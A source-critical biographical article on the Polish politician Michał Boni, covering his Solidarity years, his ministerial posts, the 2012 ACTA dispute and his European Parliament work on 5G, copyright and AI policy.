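# Michał Boni: career in Polish government, the European Parliament and digital policy

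## Education, Solidarity and labour policy, 1954 to 2007

Michał Boni, born in Poznań in 1954, is a Polish politician and academic. He was Minister of Labour and Social Policy in 1991, head of Prime Minister Donald Tusk's strategic advisers from 2008, Minister of Administration and Digitization from 2011 to 2013 and a Member of the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019. Before he first became a minister, he taught at the University of Warsaw and worked for Solidarity, the trade union and opposition movement founded in 1980.

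### Training and university work

Boni graduated from the University of Warsaw and lectured for many years in its Department of Polish Culture, according to the EPP Group's *Michał BONI*, a biography from his former centre-right group in the European Parliament. A short profile on fgtime.pl, *Boni Michał*, dates his doctorate in the humanities to 1986 and lists him as an *adiunkt*, roughly an assistant professor, from 1977 to 1989. Polish universities normally reserve that rank for people with a doctorate, so he probably held a more junior post until 1986. The doctorate came from the University of Warsaw, according to Aspen Institute CE's *Michal Boni*.

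SWPS University, his present employer, describes him in *Michał Boni* as a political scientist and a media and cultural researcher, with interests in digitalization, intellectual property and data protection. That description fits his later work, but his academic background before 1989 was in the humanities, and he came to labour policy through a trade union.

### Solidarity and the weekly "Wola"

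Solidarity grew out of a wave of strikes in the summer of 1980, as Instytut Pamięci Narodowej's *Encyklopedia Solidarności* recounts. It was a trade union independent of the ruling communist party, and under its chairman, Lech Wałęsa, it also became a mass movement for political freedom. It operated openly for sixteen months, until the authorities imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. Europejskie Centrum Solidarności's *Opozycja demokratyczna w PRL w latach 1976–1981* (2024) describes how the activists who had come forward during those months became the core of an underground organisation. The union regained legal status in 1989.

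The EPP Group, Aspen Institute CE and Knowledge4Innovation's *Michał Boni* all wrongly date his involvement in the Solidarity "underground" from 1980, when the union was still operating openly. The European Economic Congress' *Michał Boni*, a conference biography and the fullest account of his early career, more accurately dates his involvement in the movement, rather than the underground, from 1980. Several of these texts share whole sentences and evidently derive from one original, probably his own, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

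Boni's biographies present him mainly as an editor in the underground. According to Knowledge4Innovation, he was editor-in-chief of the weekly "Wola" from March 1983 until 1989, and from 1987 he also led Solidarity at the University of Warsaw. "Wola" means "will" and is also the name of a Warsaw district. The Open Society Archives in Budapest hold number 28 of the paper, *Wola* (1982), and their catalogue gives a print run of 2,000 to 12,000 copies, made with duplicators, screen printing and offset. The paper was therefore well established before Boni took it over. The historian Paweł Sowiński (2005), in *"Wola", czyli wolność, MKK, tygodnik, Grupa Polityczna (1982-1989)*, treats it as both a weekly and a political group.

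Boni's editorship is plausible, but the claim rests on his own account, and no independent record has come to light. A catalogue entry for number 88, *Wola* (1984), from early in his reported editorship, lists six associated names, but not Boni's. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the list includes Pope John Paul II and so is not a masthead, and editors of illegal papers had good reason to leave their names out. A Michał Boni also published a seven-page article in the journal "Kultura Niezależna" ("Independent Culture") in 1988, catalogued as Boni (1988). The subject would suit a lecturer in Polish culture, but the entry gives no other details about the writer.

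Boni joined Solidarity's national leadership in 1989 and in 1990 chaired its board in Mazowsze, the region around Warsaw. The fgtime.pl profile lists him as head of the region from 1989. The difference may come from a change in the region's organisation. According to Grzegorz Majchrzak's entry *Jankowski Maciej Stanisław* in the encyclopedia of Solidarity, Maciej Jankowski sat on a provisional regional board from February 1989 and on its regular successor from January 1990. He became vice-chairman that year and chairman in 1991. His promotion fits the date when Boni left the union for the government.

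### The labour ministry in 1991

Boni became Minister of Labour and Social Policy in the government of Jan Krzysztof Bielecki, who was prime minister from January to December 1991. He had to deal with unemployment, which the Polish state had almost no experience of handling. Under central planning, state enterprises kept more workers than they needed, so open unemployment hardly existed. In January 1990 the first non-communist government freed most prices and cut subsidies. Enterprises that could no longer cover their losses began to lay off workers, and the collapse of trade with the Soviet Union in 1991 deepened the slump.

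The Central Statistical Office's figures for registered unemployment show the speed of the change.

| Date | Registered unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 1990 | 56,000 | 0.3% |
| End of 1990 | 1.1 million | 6.5% |
| End of 1991 | 2.2 million | 12.2% |
| End of 1992 | 2.5 million | 14.3% |
| End of 1993 | 2.9 million | 16.4% |

The number of people out of work roughly doubled in the year that Boni ran the ministry. The increase is a poor measure of his performance, because its causes lay in the wider economy and in earlier decisions. The ministry had to register the unemployed, pay them benefits and help some of them back to work, using a benefit system that lawmakers had designed when they expected far fewer claimants. The first unemployment law, from December 1989, set no time limit on benefits.

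While Boni was minister, parliament passed the Act on Employment and Unemployment of 16 October 1991, which limited unemployment benefits for most claimants to twelve months. As the first claimants reached the limit in 1992, the share of registered unemployed people receiving benefits fell from about four fifths at the end of 1991 to about half at the end of 1992. The change contained the cost to the budget, but many of the long-term unemployed lost their benefits while jobs were still scarce.

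Earlier that year, on 23 May, parliament had passed three acts on trade unions, employers' organisations and collective disputes, which together gave Poland a legal framework for bargaining between independent unions and employers.

Boni's personal role in these policies is hard to establish. He sat in the cabinet and headed the ministry responsible for labour policy, while the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed the laws. His biographies give the office and the year but do not credit him with any particular measure from 1991. The benefit limit became law during his term, but it is unclear whether he devised it.

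### Deputy minister and member of the Sejm, 1991 to 1993

Boni won a seat in the Sejm in October 1991, in Poland's first fully democratic parliamentary election. In December, Jan Olszewski's government replaced Bielecki's, and Jerzy Kropiwnicki succeeded Boni as labour minister. Boni returned to the ministry in 1992 as secretary of state, a senior deputy minister outside the cabinet, and stayed until 1993. His responsibilities included labour market policy.

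For at least part of this time he worked under Jacek Kuroń, a veteran of the opposition who had run the ministry before Boni and took charge of it again in 1992. The government's largest labour initiative of the period was the Pact on State Enterprises, which Kuroń championed and the government signed with unions and employers in February 1993. It promised employees a say in how their firm would be privatised and better protection, including a fund to cover wages if an employer became insolvent. In return, the government hoped the unions would agree to faster privatisation.

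*Michał Boni*, a profile by the Martens Centre, the Brussels think tank where he is a research associate, says he led "major labour market reforms" as secretary of state, a stronger claim than the other biographies make. He probably had an important role, because a deputy minister in charge of labour market policy would normally prepare legislation and negotiate over it. But Kuroń held the political responsibility, and Boni's post alone does not show that he led the reforms. The European Economic Congress gives a safer description, that he was responsible for labour market policy among other things.

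The government fell in May 1993 on a no-confidence motion from Solidarity's own deputies. President Wałęsa dissolved the Sejm, and its term ended on 31 May, along with Boni's time as a deputy.

### The Institute of Public Affairs

Boni was a councillor in the Warsaw commune of Centrum from 1994 to 1996. In 1995 he became director of a programme on social policy reform at the Stefan Batory Foundation, a grant-making body that the financier George Soros had established. In 1996 and 1997 he directed the Institute of Public Affairs, a think tank in Warsaw.

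The fgtime.pl profile calls Boni the founder as well as the head of the Institute of Public Affairs. The institute's own description gives 1995 as its founding year and names no founder. Aleksander Smolar, a former president of the Batory Foundation, gave a different account in *The Institute of Public Affairs*, an interview recorded in September 2017. He recalled that he and Krzysztof Michalski set up the institute, and that the foundation gave it two existing programmes as a starting point. Jan Rokita ran the one on public administration reform. The other, on social policy, was preparing proposals for a future government while the post-communist left was in power. Kuroń had been its first head, and Boni succeeded him.

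Smolar was speaking about his own achievement more than twenty years after the event. He also mistakenly placed Boni's term as minister after his service as Kuroń's deputy, when it came before. Even so, his version explains how Boni could be called a founder, since Boni ran one of the two programmes from which the institute grew and became its director soon afterwards. All the accounts support describing Boni as an early director, but only one profile calls him a founder.

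### Adviser to government and business, 1998 to 2007

Jerzy Buzek formed a centre-right government in 1997, and Boni returned to the labour ministry the following year as the minister's chief adviser. The European Economic Congress, the EPP Group and Knowledge4Innovation say he held this post until 2001, while Aspen Institute CE says he left in 2000. The three that give 2001 use nearly the same sentence, so their agreement does not settle the date. The later date would mean he stayed until the year Buzek's government left office.

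After that Boni worked mainly for business and on planning EU funds. A former union chairman, he advised Lewiatan, the Polish confederation of private employers, from 2002 to 2007. Until 2007 he also advised Enterprise Investors, a private equity firm, on personnel management.

Boni's work on EU funds was closer to what he did next. He was one of the main experts on Poland's National Development Plan for 2007–2013, which covered the country's investment priorities and the use of European money. He also sat on a scientific committee for evaluating development programmes. The European Economic Congress dates that membership from 1994, probably a misprint for 2004, when Poland joined the EU and gained access to the funds. When Tusk brought him back into government in January 2008, Boni had worked on employment for a union, a ministry and an employers' confederation, and had several years' experience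 of long-term planning.

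## Government strategist and digitization minister, 2008 to 2013

In January 2008 Boni became a secretary of state in the Chancellery, the Polish prime minister's office. That year he also took charge of its new Team of Strategic Advisers. For almost four years he worked on long-term plans and, from 2009, coordinated other ministers' work. In November 2011 Tusk gave him his own ministry. Two months later he was defending a copyright treaty while thousands of people protested against it in the streets.

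### The Team of Strategic Advisers

Polish prime ministers had few staff of their own for planning policy. According to *Zmiany organizacji rządu Donalda Tuska*, an analysis from before March 2009 by the think tank Instytut Sobieskiego, ministers arrived with their own plans, and the government's programme was largely a collection of them. A prime minister who later disagreed with a minister over policy could do little except dismiss them. Western European heads of government had expert staffs who could draft a programme and offer alternatives to the ministries' proposals.

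The new team partly filled this gap. Its early work covered entry to the euro, a programme to keep more people over 50 in work, and the country's long-term economic and social problems. After Tusk's first year in office, the advisers proposed bringing the government's many strategies under a single long-term one, checking selected regulations against its aims, and planning more than a year ahead. Instytut Sobieskiego considered this a first step, but not enough. The advisers could not review or change what ministries produced, and a written strategy would not make a minister accept their corrections.

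Boni nevertheless influenced current policy from the start. In April 2008, *Prawdziwy mózg Tuska* ("Tusk's Real Brain") (Raduła, 2008) described him as the head of one of two centres working on health reform and an occasional rival of the health minister, Ewa Kopacz. Politicians whom Raduła cited said Tusk had turned to Boni because Kopacz's proposals were not good enough. People who tell such stories often have a stake in the quarrel, so the details are uncertain, but Boni evidently had a reputation for power within three months of his arrival.

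### A seat in the cabinet

President Lech Kaczyński appointed Boni to the cabinet on 15 January 2009, at Tusk's request. The official record is *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej* (2009), in Monitor Polski. The profile on fgtime.pl wrongly dates his time as minister from 2008. He had no ministry to run, and Tusk set out his duties in a regulation of 30 January 2009, published in Dziennik Ustaw, Poland's journal of laws.

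Under the regulation, Boni chaired the Standing Committee of the Council of Ministers, where ministry representatives review drafts and try to settle disputes before the cabinet decides. He continued to lead the strategic advisers, coordinated the government's work plan and checked whether ministries met their deadlines. With the prime minister's authorisation, he could demand documents from any part of the government administration and call meetings of officials. If a matter belonged to more than one office, he could choose which minister would handle it.

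These powers addressed part of Instytut Sobieskiego's criticism, because the chief strategist now also ran the committee through which government business passed. He could monitor and coordinate the ministries, but the regulation gave him no right to rewrite their drafts. His authority still depended heavily on Tusk's support.

### Poland 2030

The team's main work was the report *Poland 2030*, which Boni edited and wrote with fifteen co-authors (Boni et al., 2009, *Wyzwania rozwojowe*). Tusk presented it on 17 June 2009 (Pazdan, 2009, *Poland 2030. Development challenges*), shortly after the twentieth anniversary of the election that ended communist rule. Buzek's government had adopted a strategy called "Poland 2025" in 2000, so the Martens Centre overstates when it calls *Poland 2030* the country's first long-term strategic document since 1989.

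Boni and his colleagues noted that in twenty years Polish GDP per head had risen from about 30% to nearly 55% of the average for the fifteen countries that were in the EU before 2004, and the proportion of young people in higher education had risen from 10% to 40%. But they believed that the two projects that had driven this progress, the change of economic system and entry to the EU, could not produce much more of it. They warned of "development drift", in which governments put off difficult choices and plan only as far as the next election.

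The report supported this warning with international comparisons. In a competitiveness ranking of 134 countries for 2008–2009, Poland came 53rd overall but 128th for both the transparency of government decisions and the quality of its roads. The employment rate was below 60%, according to *Podsumowanie raportu „Polska 2030. Wyzwania rozwojowe”* (2010), an official summary of the report.

The report has a chapter for each of ten challenges:

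- growth and competitiveness
- demography
- employment and an adaptable workforce
- infrastructure
- energy and climate security
- the knowledge economy
- regional cohesion
- social cohesion
- an effective state
- social capital, meaning the trust that lets people cooperate

Boni and his colleagues linked these through a model they called "polarisation and diffusion". They accepted that the big cities would grow fastest and wanted the state to support that growth, while using better transport, schools and internet access to help people elsewhere take part and share in the gains. In the section on welfare, which reflects Boni's background in labour policy, they wanted fewer unconditional payments and more support tied to finding work.

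According to Rzeczpospolita's *Drifting or developing*, Boni told a forum in Krynica that drift would mean growth of 2 to 3% a year, with fewer people working and more living on benefits. With the right reforms, he said, Poland could keep up growth of 4 to 5% until 2030.

Many of the recommendations were general, but three were specific enough to compare with later events.

| Proposal in 2009 | Outcome |
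|---|---|
| The same retirement age for women and men | In 2012 parliament voted to raise both ages gradually to 67. The Law and Justice party, which took power in November 2015, restored 60 for women and 65 for men from October 2017. |
| Entry to the euro area within the next few years | Poland has kept the złoty. |
| Nuclear power as an addition to the energy supply | The government adopted a nuclear programme in 2014, but Poland still has no working nuclear power station. |

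The economy did better than this record suggests. Growth in the 2010s averaged a little under 4% a year, between Boni's two scenarios. 4liberty.eu's 2025 article *Will Deregulation in Poland and Europe Accelerate Growth?* quotes the report's claim that poor economic regulation weakened Poland's position, and adds that Poland still ranks low on regulation yet has been among Europe's growth leaders for fifteen years. Boni and his colleagues identified lasting weaknesses but overstated the contrast between reform and drift.

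### From report to official strategy

The cabinet accepted the report as a green paper, a basis for discussion, without committing itself to the proposals. The report did lead to a reorganisation of government planning. Poland had 42 strategic documents in force, and in November 2009 the government adopted a plan to replace them with nine. Boni was to coordinate the one on human capital. He presented the scheme to a government committee in December 2010 in a set of slides, *Polska 2030* (Boni, 2010), in which he assigned each of the nine to a responsible office.

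The long-term national strategy took much longer than planned. According to the official summary, the government meant to adopt a timetable with its main goals and milestones in 2010. Monitor Polski's *Uchwała Nr 16 Rady Ministrów* (2013) records that the cabinet adopted the full strategy on 5 February 2013. By then Boni was a minister, and the document carried the name of his ministry.

The later document kept the 2009 report's diagnosis, updated for the financial crisis, but replaced its "polarisation and diffusion" model with one of "territorial balancing". It still treated the big cities as essential to Poland's competitiveness, but gave much more weight to bringing in the poorer regions. This was a substantial concession, because the earlier model had been the 2009 report's central idea.

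Boni also initiated and edited "Youth 2011", a report on young Poles that the Chancellery published. The sociologist Krystyna Szafraniec wrote it, though the Martens Centre calls Boni its co-author. He returned to the subject with "Youth 2018".

### The Ministry of Administration and Digitization

Tusk's coalition won the election of October 2011, and Boni joined the new cabinet on 18 November as an independent. His ministry, created three days later, took over public administration and government computer systems from the Ministry of Interior and Administration, and telecommunications from the Ministry of Infrastructure. In Poland 2030, Boni's team had called for faster internet connections and more public services online. These tasks had belonged to different ministries, and the reorganisation gave both to Boni.

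Boni's remit also included religious denominations and national minorities. He oversaw the Office of Electronic Communications, which regulates the telecoms market, and the Chief Surveyor, who is responsible for maps and land records. A new government dissolved the ministry in November 2015 and later transferred its digital work to a Ministry of Digital Affairs.

The fgtime.pl profile calls Boni the first minister of digitization in Central and Eastern Europe. He may have been the first with that title, but he was not the first to do the job, since Slovenia had a minister for the information society from 2001 to 2004.

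### The ACTA dispute

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, was a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights. The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it between 2008 and 2010, largely in secret. Signatories had to let courts award damages, let customs officers stop suspected counterfeits and treat deliberate commercial-scale piracy as a crime. On the internet, they had to act against people who broke copy protection and encourage businesses to cooperate against infringement. Opponents feared that this cooperation would turn internet providers into censors. The treaty also allowed, but did not require, signatories to let authorities order providers to identify customers suspected of infringement.

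The Polish government decided to sign the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) on 25 November 2011, four days after Boni's ministry opened. Ministers approved the decision by circulating papers, without discussing it at a cabinet meeting. In January 2012 officials met campaigners and companies at the Chancellery under the new ministry's auspices, though Boni did not attend. Participants learned that the signing was about a week away. On 19 January a foundation that had campaigned against the treaty for a year told the mainstream media about the planned signing, according to *ACTA "uprising" in Poland*, an account by the European digital rights network EDRi.

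Protests spread online, and hackers attacked government websites. On 23 January Boni met Tusk and the culture minister, Bogdan Zdrojewski, then confirmed that Poland would sign the treaty. He said it "in no way changes Polish laws or the rights of Internet users", as quoted in Associated Press' *Poland defends stance on treaty after web attacks* (2012).

According to Global Voices' *Poland* (2012), Boni also told a radio station that it was too late to refuse to sign the treaty, because Poland had joined the negotiations in 2008 and all the other European countries had already signed. He was wrong about the other countries. The EU countries were due to sign on 26 January, and five of them, including Germany and the Netherlands, did not sign that day. Boni suggested that Poland attach a clause explaining how it interpreted the treaty.

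Ministers also disagreed about whether the government had consulted properly. Zdrojewski insisted that it had, while Boni regretted that it had not and promised a thorough consultation after the signing. Krytyka Polityczna, a left-wing publication, treated the contradiction as a sign that the government had no consistent message. The ombudsman, Irena Lipowicz, and the head of the data protection authority, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had asked the government not to sign.

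Boni's admission was more candid than his colleague's position, but a consultation held after the signing could not affect the decision. His own team had complained in Poland 2030 that public authorities communicated their aims clumsily and in one direction.

Poland's ambassador signed the treaty in Tokyo on 26 January. Thousands of people demonstrated that day in freezing weather in Warsaw, Kraków, Kielce and other cities (Iptegrity, *Polish protests force U-turn on ACTA*). Some protesters taped their mouths shut (Associated Press, *Poland signs copyright treaty that drew protests*, 2012). The legal scholar Katarzyna Gracz later cited an estimate that about 100,000 people took part over many weeks (*Follow-up to the anti-ACTA protests*).

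Tusk at first said he would not give in to "blackmail". On 3 February he suspended ratification and accepted that the government had not consulted everyone involved, as reported in *Poland freezes anti-piracy pact ratification* (2012). He wanted a wider discussion that would include internet users and the data protection office, and said parliament might not approve the treaty if it conflicted with Polish law, according to Associated Press (2012). Boni had ruled out any change to Polish law eleven days earlier, but Tusk now treated the question as open.

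Later that month Tusk said he had been wrong about ACTA. The activist Michał Woźniak had not expected this, and took it as a clear sign that Poland would not ratify the treaty (Woźniak, in *Polish PM on ACTA*). The protests had meanwhile spread to other European countries. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, so the EU could not join it.

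### Internet freedom, data protection and open data

After the ACTA dispute, the government opened more of its internet policy to outside groups. Gracz describes a round table on the role of intellectual property in the information society as one consequence of the protests. Boni hosted a Congress of Freedom on the Internet and organised a consultation on digital privacy and data protection, according to his profile at Knowledge4Innovation. The 2013 long-term strategy also included a commitment to involve citizens in government through consultation and public debate. Poland 2030 had already included this idea, but the ACTA protests had shown that ignoring it could provoke public opposition.

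The data protection consultation concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the EU's largest legislative projects of the decade. The European Commission proposed it on 25 January 2012, the day before Poland signed ACTA, to replace a 1995 directive. EU countries had written that directive into national law in different ways, whereas a regulation applies directly in all of them.

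The GDPR governs how companies and public bodies may use information about identifiable people. They need a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, and may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. People can ask to see their data, correct it and, in some circumstances, have it deleted. Regulators can impose heavy fines for violations. Boni's ministry was responsible for Poland's position in the negotiations between governments, and he later worked on data protection as a Member of the European Parliament.

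In 2012 the ministry proposed a law on open public resources, which would have made it easier for anyone to reuse material that the state had produced or paid for, including educational, scientific and cultural works. Authors' and publishers' groups objected that the plan threatened their copyright. The proposal did not become law, but in 2016 parliament passed a narrower act on the reuse of public-sector information.

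### The Digital Poland programme

Boni's most expensive project was the Digital Poland programme for 2014–2020, which had about €2.17 billion in EU funding. About €1.02 billion of this was for fast internet connections, €950 million for online public services and open government, €145 million for digital skills, and the rest for administration. Knowledge4Innovation calls Boni the programme's creator, and fgtime.pl calls him its author.

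There is good evidence that Boni shaped the EU-funded Digital Poland programme. His ministry's long-term strategy had a section called "Digital Poland" with the same three priorities in the same order: broadband for everyone, electronic services that would give people a reason to use it, and training for those at risk of exclusion, such as older people who did not use the internet. He was not the programme's sole author, though, because his ministry prepared it with the ministry in charge of EU funds, which then managed the money. The European Commission approved the programme in December 2014, more than a year after he left office, so other ministers were responsible for how Poland spent the funds.

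Tusk reshuffled his cabinet in November 2013, and Boni's term ended on the 27th. Rafał Trzaskowski, a Member of the European Parliament from Tusk's party, Civic Platform, succeeded him on 3 December.

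## Member of the European Parliament, 2014 to 2019

In May 2014, six months after leaving the government, Boni won a seat in the European Parliament as a Civic Platform candidate in the Warsaw constituency. He joined the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the chamber. According to the Parliament's record, he was a full member of the civil liberties committee (LIBE) for the whole term and a substitute on the committee for industry, research and energy (ITRE). In March 2017 he also joined the constitutional affairs committee.

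He was also vice-chair of the delegation that meets members of Moldova's parliament and a founding member of the Digital Agenda Intergroup. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes the intergroup as an informal cross-party network of members interested in digital technology. It began in December 2014 and had no formal role in legislation.

### What Boni was responsible for

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and most of them pass only if the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on the same text. The Parliament had 751 members in this period, so a few people in the committees did most of the detailed work. A rapporteur drafts the lead committee's report and negotiates compromises. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. Another committee with an interest in the subject can send the lead committee an opinion,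 usually a list of amendments, which the lead committee is mostly free to ignore. The Parliament also calls the member who drafts an opinion a rapporteur, so a biography can easily overstate that role.

In a later speaker profile, the European Economic Congress calls Boni "responsible for many reports" and lists the GDPR, 5G, interoperability, the European Open Science Cloud, the re-use of public information, ePrivacy and AI. Parltrack, an independent site that republishes the Parliament's data, gives his formal roles in *5 Opinions of Michał BONI* and on its pages for individual files. The table lists these roles alongside the lead rapporteurs and includes copyright, which the profile omits.

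| File | Boni's role | Lead rapporteur |
|---|---|---|
| ISA², a programme to help public administrations' computer systems work together (2015) | Shadow rapporteur for the EPP | Carlos Zorrinho |
| European Cloud Initiative, including the Open Science Cloud for research data (2017) | Author of the LIBE opinion | Jerzy Buzek |
| Civil law rules on robotics (2017) | Author of the LIBE opinion | Mady Delvaux |
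| 5G and the gigabit society (2017) | Rapporteur | Michał Boni |
| Copyright directive (2019) | Author of the LIBE opinion | Axel Voss |
| Industrial policy on AI and robotics (2019) | Author of the LIBE opinion | Ashley Fox |

5G was the only subject in the profile on which Boni took the full lead. The claim about interoperability is probably based on his work on the ISA² programme. Parltrack's *Activities of Michał BONI related to 2014/0185(COD)* includes his amendment adding a new aim to the programme, making it easier for businesses and citizens to re-use data. Other members led the better-known 2019 laws that linked the EU's border and police databases.

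The claim about the GDPR is the weakest. The Parliament settled its negotiating position in March 2014, before Boni joined, and Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, led its talks with the Council. Boni was on the committee that handled the regulation, but he had more formal responsibility for it earlier, as a minister.

Neoklis Sylikiotis was rapporteur for the 2019 directive on re-using public sector information, which widened access to data held by public bodies and publicly owned companies. Marju Lauristin, and then Birgit Sippel, was rapporteur for ePrivacy, a proposal to extend the confidentiality rules for phone calls to services such as WhatsApp. Governments never agreed with the Parliament on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Boni could at most have negotiated for the EPP on either proposal.

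The profile also omits a binding law on which Boni was rapporteur. Parltrack's *7 Reports of Michał BONI* lists the regulation on tyre labels, which tell buyers about fuel efficiency, grip and noise. The EU adopted the regulation in 2020, after he had left Parliament. Other reports dealt with control measures for new synthetic drugs.

### 5G and the gigabit society

In 2010 the EU had set two internet speed targets for 2020: at least 30 megabits per second (Mbps) available everywhere, and subscriptions of 100 Mbps or more in half of all households. By 2015, fixed networks offered 30 Mbps to 71% of homes, but only 11% had subscriptions of 100 Mbps or more, and rural areas lagged behind cities. In September 2016 the Commission proposed that by 2025 every household should have access to 100 Mbps, upgradable to a gigabit, and that 5G should cover all urban areas and the main roads and railways.

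The European Parliament's *Internet connectivity for growth, competitiveness and cohesion* (2017) records that Boni drafted its response, which the industry committee adopted in May 2017. The response supported the targets and urged governments to coordinate better so that 5G would avoid the delays that had held back 4G. Agence Europe's *Parliament offers decisive support for 5G development* reported that the response also recommended a strong fibre network to carry the traffic, a European goal of connecting all new vehicles to 5G, and links between ambulances and their base stations. The article also noted the main obstacle, a €155 billion shortfall in the investment needed to meet the targets.

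The full Parliament adopted the text on 1 June 2017 by 516 votes to 65, with 42 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. As a resolution on the Parliament's own initiative, it had no legal force.

The main dispute was over who would pay for the networks and what they would get in return. Large operators, many of them former state monopolies, wanted fewer obligations to open their lines to competitors. Smaller companies that rented those lines feared that lighter rules would let the old monopolies re-establish themselves on fibre networks. In *A new framework for the future connectivity of European users*, published on the blog of ETNO, the large operators' association, Boni (2016) called for a single European market for networks in place of 28 national ones and a new definition of regulatory obligations. He also wanted clear rules for all players, set in advance, and competition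 rules to keep the market open. He was sympathetic to ETNO's case but did not call for deregulation.

The binding rules came in the European Electronic Communications Code of December 2018, for which Pilar del Castillo was rapporteur. It allowed lighter regulation where operators invested together in new fibre networks, and required governments to open the main 5G frequencies by the end of 2020. Poland missed that deadline by almost three years, completing its main 5G auction in October 2023.

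### The copyright directive

In March 2017, five years after defending ACTA, Boni took responsibility for LIBE's opinion on a new copyright directive. Sites such as YouTube earn advertising revenue from videos that their users upload, many of which contain other people's music or film. Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, a passive host is not liable for infringements it does not know about, provided it removes them once it learns of them. The directive also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post. The music industry argued that these protections let the platforms pay artists too little.

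The Commission tried to deal with this in Article 13 of its 2016 proposal. Services that stored "large amounts" of uploaded works would have to carry out their agreements with rightholders or block works that rightholders had identified. The Commission gave "effective content recognition technologies", meaning automatic filters, as an example of a suitable measure.

Boni restricted his draft, the European Parliament's *Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2017), almost entirely to this article. He made four main changes:

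- He deleted the reference to content recognition, arguing that the law should not favour a technology and that small firms and startups had limited means.
- He exempted every service that qualified for the protections of the 2000 directive.
- He required the remaining services only to make their licensing agreements work, and ruled out general monitoring.
- He gave users the right to go to court if a platform blocked something they were entitled to post.

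The second change would have left Article 13 with little effect. The article would not have covered passive hosts, and services that actively promoted uploads already risked liability. For rightholders, the purpose of the reform was to cover platforms that claimed to be passive.

LIBE adopted the opinion on 20 November 2017 by 36 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions. Members from the radical left to the centre-right supported it, although two of Boni's EPP colleagues voted against, as the European Parliament's roll call shows. The committee had added a duty to remove or license infringing works after a complaint, and a protection for ordinary links. It also dropped the words "large amounts", a change that could have brought in smaller services.

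Opponents of filtering were pleased, with reservations. CopyBuzz, a website that campaigned against Article 13, called Boni's draft a "pragmatic middle ground" but would have preferred to delete Article 13. After the vote, CopyBuzz's *Once More EP Shows Council the Road to © Common Sense* praised the committee for defending fundamental rights.

The legal affairs committee, which led on the directive, took the opposite position. In June 2018 it approved a text that would require platforms to filter uploads, and artists welcomed it because they felt existing rules did not protect them well enough, as Euronews (2018) reported. The full Parliament first refused to open negotiations based on that text, then approved a revised version in September. It passed the final directive on 26 March 2019 by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions.

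Article 13 became Article 17. It makes large sharing platforms liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made their best efforts to obtain a licence and to block the works that rightholders identify. They can no longer rely on the 2000 exemption in these cases. But the directive bars general monitoring, gives users a complaints procedure and access to the courts, and sets lighter duties for small, new services. Boni and other critics had sought such safeguards, but he lost on the central question of which platforms the article should cover. Poland challenged the article at the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld it in April 2022. The judges accepted that platforms would often need filters, but considered the safeguards sufficient.

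Boni returned to the issue in February 2019, when he proposed amendments to a regulation on terrorist content online. Parltrack's list of the amendments shows that he again wanted to protect free expression and prevent a general duty to monitor.

### Robotics and liability

The Parliament's first major text on AI was a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. Its rapporteur, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, wanted the Commission to propose new rules on who should pay when a robot causes harm. If a machine learns and makes its own decisions, a victim may be unable to show that the manufacturer or the user was at fault.

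Boni was more cautious. Parltrack's *Activities of Michał BONI related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 35 amendments, to Delvaux's draft and to another committee's opinion. In one, he reported the view of researchers and innovators in the sector that it might be "too early to create a liability framework" and that creating one could hinder innovation. In another, he pointed out that existing rules on defective products and on harmful use already applied to robots and AI. He also wanted a flexible definition of both terms, digital skills in education from the first years of school, and more work on making robots predictable and easy for people to direct.

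The Parliament nevertheless asked for liability legislation and suggested that the Commission consider giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons". The EU eventually took an approach closer to Boni's. In 2024 it extended its product liability law to software, including AI, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### The AI resolution of 2019

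By 2018 the Commission had published an AI strategy and governments were preparing their own. In an article in The European Files' *AI Strategy for Europe* (2018), Boni wrote that "everything is about data" and that the more of it companies could use to train AI, the better the results would be. He also wanted people of all ages to learn how to work with AI, and the authorities to decide where strict rules were necessary and where codes of conduct would be enough. He argued that AI had to be secure, explainable and respectful of privacy to win trust. He did not explain how to reconcile the demand for as much data as possible with the GDPR's limits on collecting it.

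LIBE's opinion on AI, which Boni drafted that autumn, put much more weight on the second half of this argument. The committee adopted it on 10 December 2018 by 30 votes to none, with one abstention. The text is the European Parliament's *w sprawie kompleksowej europejskiej polityki przemysłowej w dziedzinie sztucznej inteligencji i robotyki* (2018). Its main demands were that:

- any future EU rules on AI should guarantee privacy and the principles of data protection
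- people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and how it uses their data
- developers should train algorithms on accurate and representative data
- regulators or independent auditors should be able to examine automated decisions
- a named person should bear legal responsibility for every robot or AI system
- the Commission should publish, as open source, all algorithms developed with public money

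Some of this came from earlier research. The opinion's five general principles closely follow the "Principles of Robotics" that British academics drew up in 2010. LIBE kept the principle that robots should not be designed mainly to kill or harm people, but left out the British exception for national security. The opening paragraphs of Boni's draft, which survive in Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Romeo FRANZ related to 2018/2088(INI)*, resemble recommendations in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The paragraphs concern cooperation with researchers to prevent misuse, and the threat that misuse poses to digital, physical and political security.

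Other members also contributed, including Kostas Chrysogonos of Greece. Parltrack's records list the call for auditors, or even "software watchdogs", among his amendments. But the paragraphs on malicious use and data protection come from Boni's draft.

LIBE's opinion visibly influenced the European Parliament's final resolution, *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). At least nine paragraphs of the resolution closely follow the opinion, including those on malicious use, data protection, discrimination by algorithms and the right to human intervention. LIBE's status as an "associated committee" on this file probably helped, since the industry committee had to accept its amendments on matters that belonged exclusively to LIBE.

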